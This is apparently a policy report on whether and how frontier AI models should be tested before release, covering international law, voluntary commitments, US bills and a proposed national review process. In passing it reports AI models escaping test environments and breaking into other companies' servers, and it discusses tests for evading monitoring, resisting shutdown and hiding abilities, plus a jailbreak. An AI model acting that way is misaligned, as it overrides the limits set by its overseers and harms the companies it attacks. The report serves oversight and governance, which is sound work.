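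Other governments have published methods or drafted laws. Singapore's testing toolkit lists specific technical attacks, but companies don't have to use it. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its own agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would put binding duties on developers, but none had passed by 30 July. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

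### Does Europe regulate, America leave alone and China control?

*Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU as precautionary, the United States as market-driven and China as state-centric. Its comparison covers rehabilitation robots, debt collection and the allocation of computing power. This is a version of the usual summary, and it works less well for the release of a frontier model.

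It is most accurate about Europe, where the company in the example has the most demanding legal duties and faces by far the largest fines. But the company can launch there without waiting for a reply, although people who hear that Europe regulates may assume that it approves models.

The US Congress has passed no law requiring tests before release, and the government largely leaves open-weight models alone. But in June the executive branch forced two leading models offline because of their hacking abilities. Neither the EU nor China is publicly known to have done this to a frontier model for that reason. An American developer has fewer written duties than it would in Europe, but it has less idea of what might lead the government to intervene.

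China controls which chatbots the public can use and what they may say, but its filing process does not test for dangerous capabilities or cover internal use.

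## International law, ethical norms and government commitments

No treaty specifically requires frontier models to be tested before release. But states have long had a duty not to let activities on their territory harm other countries, and some lawyers argue that this duty already requires governments to have dangerous models assessed. Governments and companies have also made many promises about testing, most of which are not legally binding.

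### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The legal argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other countries.
2. If a planned activity carries such a risk, the state must see that someone assesses it beforehand.
3. Some frontier models carry such a risk.
4. Nobody can assess that risk properly without testing the model.
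5. A state that hosts a frontier developer must therefore see that someone tests its models before release.

The classic authority for the first premise is the Trail Smelter case. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on how the smelter could operate. Eight years later, in the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states.

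Coco and Dias (2024), in *‘Handle with Care’*, apply two rules of international law to AI. The Corfu Channel rule applies only if a state knew, or should have known, of an act that violated another state's rights. The "no-harm" rule from Trail Smelter applies wherever there is a risk of significant harm, even from lawful activities. It suits AI better, because releasing a model is usually legal. The UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on this rule in 2001. They cover activities that will probably cause significant harm and those with a low probability of disastrous harm. Many experts place models that might help someone build a biological weapon in the second group.

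The second premise rests mainly on the Pulp Mills case of 2010, in which Argentina sued Uruguay over mills on a river the two countries share. The ICJ held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. The assessment must come before the activity starts, and monitoring must continue afterwards. In 2015 the Court extended the principle beyond industry and found that Costa Rica had breached the duty by building a road without an assessment, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. A state can therefore breach the duty to assess before any harm occurs, whereas Coco and Dias think that it breaches the two more general rules only once harm occurs.

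The third premise became easier to defend on 23 July 2025, when the ICJ gave its advisory opinion on climate change. The Court said that the care a state must take rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. A state can't ignore plausible signs of a serious risk just because the science is unsettled, and it must seek the information it needs. *A landmark climate verdict* says the Court treated the duty to prevent significant cross-border harm as one that states owe to the whole international community. The opinion is not binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on existing duties.

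Frontier AI now shows plausible signs of serious risk. Developers have said they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and models have broken into other companies' servers during tests. The evidence of serious risk is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot that adds little to what people can already do.

For the fourth premise, Coco and Dias recommend assessments that begin at the design stage and continue after deployment. These should cover the training data and the system's accuracy, behaviour in unforeseen situations and chance of malfunction. Coco and Dias think states should avoid machine learning altogether if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions. They wrote in 2021 with military uses largely in mind. Their standard would exclude every frontier model, so a duty to test the model and reduce the risks that the tests reveal is more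 realistic.

### Causation, foreseeability and private companies

Most of these precedents concern pollution, rivers and other physical things. The International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to activities with physical effects across borders. Coco and Dias reply that states have also recognised some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue and the cost of relocating people. Several governments, including those of Estonia, Finland and France, consider due diligence a binding duty in cyberspace, but the UN's agreed text only "raises the expectation" that a state will take reasonable steps. The no-harm rule would therefore be easier to apply to a model that helps start an epidemic than to one that steals data.

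Causation is also difficult to establish. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, where the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, where the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Suppose a criminal in one country uses an American model to shut down a hospital in another. If he could have done it with a different model, the American release may not have been a factual cause. Even if he could not, his decision to attack may make the link between the release and the harm too indirect for legal causation.

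Test results would help to settle both questions. An uplift study can show how far the attacker depended on the model, and a bad result makes later harm foreseeable. A state that must actively seek information cannot excuse its ignorance by saying it did no tests. Causation matters much more to compensation after an attack than to the duty to assess beforehand.

Coco and Dias argue that states already know AI is unpredictable, so they can't excuse inaction by saying its harms were unforeseeable. The general risk is foreseeable, but a government that knows models sometimes misbehave does not know which model will do so, or how. Its general knowledge is a good reason to require tests, but not to blame it for every accident that follows.

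Private companies build most frontier models, but a state can still be responsible under international law for failing to supervise them. The smelter in the Trail case was also privately owned. The law requires the state to make a reasonable effort to prevent harm, not to succeed in every case. The companies have no duty under these rules.

The argument's bigger gap is that a state could meet the duty without ever requiring developers to get its permission. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ left each state to decide in its own law what an assessment must contain. The EU's supervised self-assessment would probably satisfy the duty. American federal practice is harder to defend because a developer can decline the review, and China's is too, because its filing test does not measure the relevant dangers. Officials who learned of a grave danger and did nothing would probably have failed to take reasonable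 care. The duty therefore supports compulsory assessment, and action on bad results, better than it supports a release gate.

Enforcement is weak too. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so an injured state might never get a hearing. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that liability rules tied to territory fit AI badly because its supply chains and harms cross borders. Tran proposes a global system of compensation and accountability, but says that rivalry between states makes this hard to achieve.

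### Human rights duties

Human rights law gives states duties towards people as well as towards other states. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They start from the interpretation of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee holds that a state must act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including diseases and environmental damage, and can violate the right even if nobody dies. The duty extends to supervising private companies and to threats that start in one country and kill people in another.

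Druzin and colleagues also cite the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm. One of their cases, *Tătar v. Romania*, comes close to imposing a duty to test. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

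Other authorities they cite support the opposite conclusion. In cases about policing, the same court has asked whether the state knew of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, a test that a speculative danger from AI would not meet. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general rule of international law. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the Human Rights Committee was willing to consider threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead but did not find a breach of the right to life.

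The argument would be stronger if it started with biological weapons, where developers have test results, instead of extinction, where experts disagree widely about the odds. The argument also applies unevenly. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, and the United States has long resisted applying it abroad. Companies have only a voluntary responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

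### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Article 16 requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is and continue throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, they must also require "testing of artificial intelligence systems before making them available for first use", and again after significant changes.

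This is the closest international law comes to an express duty to test before release, but "where appropriate" leaves each government much discretion. The convention sets no criteria for passing a test. Article 16 also requires parties to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but this concerns uses incompatible with human rights, not models too dangerous to release.

The convention's rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, which include nearly all frontier developers, a party can either apply its principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The EU, which has signed, plans to rely on the AI Act.

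There are three main exemptions:

- Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore argue that its reviews of models' hacking abilities are outside the convention.
- National defence is excluded completely.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An AI agent that escaped a test and disabled a hospital's computers would plausibly fall within the convention. It is less clear that one would if it only stole files from a software company.

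The convention binds only states that ratify it, and it needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The Biden administration signed for the United States in September 2024, but a signature alone does not oblige a country to carry out a treaty. China took no part in the negotiations. Parties must report regularly to a conference of the parties, but the convention has no court or inspectors of its own. According to its explanatory report, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, the principles were "purposefully drafted at a high level of generality". Druzin and colleagues criticise the convention for not addressing existential risk.

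### The UNESCO and OECD norms

The widest agreement on AI ethics is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries, including China, adopted in 2021. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. The recommendation calls for ethical impact assessments and says developers should broadly test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market.

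It also has a principle of proportionality, under which the use of AI should not go beyond what is necessary for a legitimate aim. This works well for a system with one purpose, such as facial recognition used to find missing children, where a city can ask whether a less intrusive method would work. A general-purpose model has no single aim to weigh against the harm. For example, both defenders and attackers can use its ability to find software flaws.

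The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Under the principles, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Developers should manage risk at each phase of a system's life, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The United States and the EU support the principles. In 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed a set of principles based on them.

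Both texts call for human oversight, meaning that people should stay in control of a system and answer for what it does. Under UNESCO's text, for example, a person should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible or concerns life and death. This provision covers how a hospital, for instance, uses AI, but not whether an official, a company or an outside expert should decide on a model's release.

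The norms also do not define an "unreasonable" risk. If two developers found the same hacking ability in their models, one could release its model with filters, the other could withhold its own, and both could honestly say they had followed the OECD principles. The norms give a legislature good reasons to require assessment, but the legislature would have to decide for itself what counts as passing.

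### What governments and companies have promised

The main political commitments are more specific about testing:

| Commitment | Who takes part | Testing before release | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Companies that choose to follow it | Internal and independent outside tests | The company addresses the risk |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, with others later | Risk assessment, with outside tests as appropriate | The company holds the model back if it cannot keep the risk below its own threshold |
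| International testing network (2024) | Public institutes from nine countries and the EU at first | Joint exercises to improve methods | No effect on a release |
| Paris Call (2026) | States and companies | Independent evaluation where appropriate | No common rule |

The Hiroshima code comes from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In 2025 the OECD added a reporting system in which companies answer the same questions about how they test models and manage risks. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The published answers make it easier to compare companies, but the companies write these descriptions themselves.

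The Seoul commitments come closest of the four to setting a safety condition for release. The signatories promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but several missed the deadline.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish details of its safety tests until weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the Seoul pledge, which Google denied. In April 2025 OpenAI made its own requirements depend partly on its rivals' conduct. Its revised framework allowed it to adjust them if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would make the adjustment public.

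The frameworks lasted, however. California now requires large developers to publish them, and the EU's Code of Practice requires risk tiers much like the Seoul thresholds. The California law applies to large developers even if they have signed no code or commitment.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is trying to help testers in different countries get similar results from the same model. Until they can, a common pass mark makes little sense. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in method, and in how they hosted the model, could affect the results. Later exercises covered ten languages and AI agents.

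### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories and notes that others can still join. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

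The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, outsiders could compare models much more easily.

The wording on independent tests is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that already lets outsiders test its models may not have to change anything. The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but few such standards exist for frontier models.

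Developers' most useful promise may be to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Rules about releases usually don't cover this period, which is when the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other companies' systems. The promise can't cover copies of open weights; for those, the signatories only acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards.

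Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks enforcement power, and notes that it has no shared risk limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that focuses mainly on self-regulation.

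### The United Nations

The UN includes the countries that the Paris Call left out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarises research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all governments can discuss it. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel cannot require a test or block a model. The General Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

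On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Speaking in Barbados at the close of a special summit on AI safety, he also called for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

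The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, and that AI should meet the same standard (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Regulators in all three industries can withhold permission. Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and common evaluation methods, but in the reported remarks he did not say who should decide on a release or what should happen to a model that fails.

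A year is little time for this. The main request in the summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was for more investment in AI capacity in the world's poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. For many of these countries' governments, access to AI is as urgent as safety, so a framework that offered only restrictions would probably win little support.

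The EU is pressing for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The EU hopes that President Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make an agreement easier to reach. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

### China's proposals and talks with the United States

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, presented in July 2025, calls for timely risk assessment, a system for testing and evaluating AI risks, and the sharing of information about threats. It also strongly emphasizes helping developing countries build and use AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

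The plan's provisions on testing are similar to those in the G7 and Paris texts, and none of them specifies what result should stop a release. Governments find it harder to agree on who should lead. China favours the UN and a new organisation based in China. American officials have been wary of global bodies, though Washington has not abandoned the idea of a forum. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that AI company leaders discussed what an OpenAI executive called a global forum for AI standards with Trump at the G7 summit in June 2026.

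Direct talks between the United States and China have produced little on testing. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement concerned military use of AI and placed no condition on the release of commercial models.

Experts from the two sides of this rivalry can agree on much more. The World Internet Conference report by Qiao and colleagues, which had Chinese and foreign contributors, urges countries to coordinate evaluations so that each can understand and check the others' evidence. Its survey of 24 countries suggests that such coordination is far off. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had a fairly stable capacity to control how AI is deployed.

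### Voluntary norms first?

One argument for starting with voluntary norms is speed, since states can issue a declaration after a day of meetings and companies can sign it alongside them. States can also revise the text as the science changes. The testing network has found that even simple tests are hard to reproduce, so a treaty that fixed today's methods might soon require the wrong ones. Voluntary work also lets governments that distrust each other compare methods without giving up control over their own companies.

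Such norms can acquire legal force later. The Seoul frameworks are one example. Norms can also gain legal force through the duty to prevent cross-border harm, because the ICJ considers international standards when it judges whether a state has been careful enough. If most governments come to expect tests for biological and cyber risks before release, a government that requires none will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care.

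Critics answer that a promise is least reliable when keeping it goes against the interests of whoever made it. A company close to launching its best model is under pressure from investors, customers and competitors, and nobody can fine it for interpreting "where appropriate" loosely. Governments have the same problem, since each may fear that being strict at home will help developers elsewhere. The developers and states that worry others most can decline to sign. A long list of declarations may also give the impression that someone is in charge, which reduces the pressure on legislatures to act.

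Voluntary cooperation works reasonably well for developing test methods and sharing results, because participants gain from it even if some countries stay out. It works much worse for promises to hold back a profitable model, because a company that keeps its promise can lose customers to one that does not. The Seoul commitments contained both kinds of promise. Publishing a safety framework became common practice and then law in some places, but the decision not to deploy a model still depends on thresholds that each company can change.

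## Proposals for a mandatory national gate and what it would require

A national law could stop developers from deciding for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. Three leading American developers and several members of Congress proposed new federal rules or testing bodies in 2026. Congress had passed none of the bills by 4 December, and several of the proposals would let a developer release a model without approval.

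### What the developers propose

Under the blueprint OpenAI published in June, CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and the developer may launch an untested model if CAISI misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, which annotated the blueprint, criticises it for not defining "severe risk", a term that several of its rules depend on. The blueprint requires evaluations for loss of control and for AI that speeds up its own development, but there is no agreed way to measure either. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies whose models it evaluates. The blueprint would also override state laws, so California's working law could stop applying years before the federal tests existed.

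Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to stop dangerous models. He wanted Trump's executive order to make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the FAA and describes a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

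The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

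The framework gives legislators options for blocking models and suggests they could begin with a lighter one. An agency could act if a company skipped a required report, if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

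Unlike the FAA, the agency would assess the risk from models "as deployed", so a dangerous model could reach the public first and the ban would apply only to its successor. One optional safeguard against overreach would also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk, so it could do nothing about a danger that government scientists could see but the company and its evaluator had both missed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for more blocking authority than existing law or the bills then in Congress offered, but some of its options would provide rather little.

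On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*

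The government could later make the test developed in the voluntary phase compulsory, creating a full release gate. Hassabis writes in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE that once the test has been shown to work, developers could offer a frontier model in the United States only if it had passed. The timing would depend largely on who decides that the test is ready, because the companies funding the body might prefer to prolong the voluntary phase.

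The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The paper argues that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but that choosing the institution was never the hard part.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which combined a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year ban on state laws about model development.

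The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Register, publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year |
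| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Have a licensed private organisation assess its risks, including those from internal use |

The private organisation would report at least every six months to the company and to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. The company would not need the organisation's approval to launch a model. But if the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This resembles the EU's approach.

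Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, focuses on the response to incidents after they happen. It covers AI systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to do so and fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

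Under the bill, incidents include an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. But the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covered its models' attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. However, the bill's definition of red teaming requires a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. The bill would be a useful addition to a release gate, but it does not require models to pass any test.

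An older Senate bill is closer to a gate because it would bar anyone from deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they complied with a Department of Energy evaluation programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

### What Congress has done since July

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).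 LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later, stronger proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act from Beyer and Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

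None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a large concession to the states. The July FRONTIER text would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of these three will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### Choosing the models

The next bill could use both compute and capabilities as triggers. Compute would give the agency early warning, and a finished model's capabilities would determine whether it needs a full review.

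A law could require notice of any training run above 10^25 FLOP and a screening test lasting a few days for the resulting model. Only models above a set level of skill in areas such as hacking or biology would go on to full review. A model trained with less compute would also go to full review if anyone's tests showed that it had the same level of skill.

The compute threshold must be able to fall as well as rise, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. The July FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic's framework allows a later switch to a threshold based on capabilities.

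Thresholds based on money protect small companies but can miss companies with dangerous models. A startup with $3 billion from investors and almost no sales would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, however capable its model was. Anthropic's framework would cover that startup if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and development.

### From training to major updates

The gate could ask for something different at each stage:

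- Before a large training run, the developer notifies the agency and shows how it will protect the model from theft.
- Before wide internal use, it tests whether the model stays within its limits and sends the results to the agency.
- Before the first outside access, the model goes through full review.
- Before public release, the agency checks that the safeguards are the ones it reviewed.
- After a major update, the model gets a shorter test, or another full review if the developer wants to publish the weights.

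The full review should come before trusted partners get the model, because their staff could misuse it or let it leak. Giving testers access should not count as release. The FRONTIER Act makes this exception for anyone whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

Internal use is the hardest stage to regulate. A gate at release would have come too late for the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, but engineers can't wait for permission every time they try a new version. A narrower rule could require permission only before a company gives a model to its whole research staff or lets it run unattended with internet access.

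For updates, the FRONTIER Act covers changes in how a developer offers a model, such as publishing its weights or letting customers train it further. This is sensible because new forms of access can increase the danger more than a small amount of extra training does.

### Access and tests

Testers need the version of the model that customers will use and a version without safeguards, equipped with the tools a skilled attacker would give it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should also try to train the safeguards away, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same.

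Anthropic would give evaluators its most capable models, unredacted reports and reasonable answers to their questions. The FRONTIER Act adds access to staff, records and systems, and requires assessors to disclose any material limit on what they could examine. A model without safeguards is dangerous in itself, so Anthropic also wants testers to protect it with care proportionate to its abilities.

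The three main kinds of test place different demands on the agency:

- For cyber risk, testers can put the model in a realistic copy of a company network and see how far it gets without help. They can also check whether it finds flaws that nobody knew about.
- For biological risk, they can compare how well people with and without the model complete the steps of making a pathogen, using harmless substitutes. Recruiting and training participants could easily take longer than 30 days, so this work has to start before the review does.
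- For loss of control, they can look for attempts to escape a test environment, avoid monitoring, resist shutdown or hide abilities. As the Institute for Security and Technology points out, nobody has an accepted method for measuring this risk, so a law should not depend on a single score.

### What counts as a pass

The test in the July FRONTIER text is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test could allow a lot of risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so a model worth $1 billion to its users would pass easily. If developers released 20 such models in a year and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2%.

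A limit on the risk that remains after safeguards would avoid this problem. It could look like this:

| What the tests find | Model on the developer's servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adds little to what people can already do | Release | Release |
| Gives an attacker substantial help | Release if the safeguards hold up | Hold unless further training fails to restore the ability |
| Could cause a catastrophe with little human help | Monitored access for approved users | Hold |

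The law or the agency would have to define what it means for safeguards to "hold up". Under one possible rule, a model would pass if experts spent 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 would have met that standard, but someone still found a narrower jailbreak, and the government then forced the model offline. The rule would therefore also have to state how serious a narrower jailbreak must be for a model to fail.

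### When the deadline passes

A 30-day limit on testing needs a rule for what happens if the tests are unfinished when the time runs out. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer launch, which gives it a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly. American drug law instead keeps the product off the market, which gives officials less reason to hurry.

If the agency missed its deadline, a developer could be allowed to launch a model on its own servers, since it could later withdraw the model. It would still have to wait for a decision before releasing open weights, which it could not recall. Time spent waiting for information from the developer would not count toward the deadline. The agency could extend a review once, for perhaps 15 days, if it published its reasons.

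### Emergency powers, appeal and publicity

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure of the July bills. It would let the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment and, in an urgent case, without first warning the developer. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

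A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can follow it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order as long as new findings support it. Breaking an order can cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the order states otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

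The bill's weakest part is access to the courts. No judge can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was justified. The June ban kept Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks, so the government could repeat it under this bill without having to defend it in an ordinary lawsuit. Letting developers ask a judge for a quick review after about a week would fix this and still allow the government to respond fast.

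The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company ask a federal appeals court for review within 60 days of an order. Before that, the company has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider. The order remains in force while the department considers the request, which fails if the department doesn't answer within five days.

The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. Congress gets a copy of every order, final or provisional, within three days. An agency running a gate could instead publish a short notice of every order and keep only the dangerous technical details secret.

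The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used another law, such as export controls, for that purpose. Officials might get around this by giving a different reason for the restriction, but repeating what happened in June would still be harder.

### How many testers would a gate need?

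Suppose five developers each release four covered models a year, and each of the 20 reviews takes one team 30 days. If teams work on one model at a time and work all year, with cover for holidays, one team can complete about 12 reviews a year and two can complete about 24.

Two teams may not be enough, because companies don't space out their releases evenly. The table shows the average wait before a review begins if models arrive at random. The last column assumes that five of the 20 models fail and need a second full review.

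| Teams | Average wait with 20 reviews | Average wait with 25 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queue grows by about 8 models a year | Queue grows by about 13 models a year |
| 2 | About a month | Queue keeps growing |
| 3 | 3 to 4 days | About 8 days |
| 4 | Less than a day | 1 to 2 days |

With two teams, a 30-day review takes about two months on average, and delays grow without limit if even a few models fail. The agency needs at least three teams, and a fourth would help when several companies launch at once.

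Suppose each team has 12 people: four for cyber risk, three for biological risk, three for loss of control and two to attack the safeguards. Three teams make 36 testers. Suppose the agency also needs 18 people to design new tests, protect the models and handle legal work. At $300,000 a person, including overheads, the 54 staff would cost about $16 million a year before computing costs.

CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, according to Axios. It completed more than 40 evaluations in roughly two years, close to the pace in this example, but no release depended on the results. A review that a company might challenge in court would need more evidence and better records. The $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI would easily cover such a gate, although CAISI has other work.

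The UK AI Security Institute is much better resourced. In 2025, it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is probably enough people for three or four teams, but they also do research and help other parts of government. The EU's AI Office, with just over 40 people in its safety unit, would struggle.

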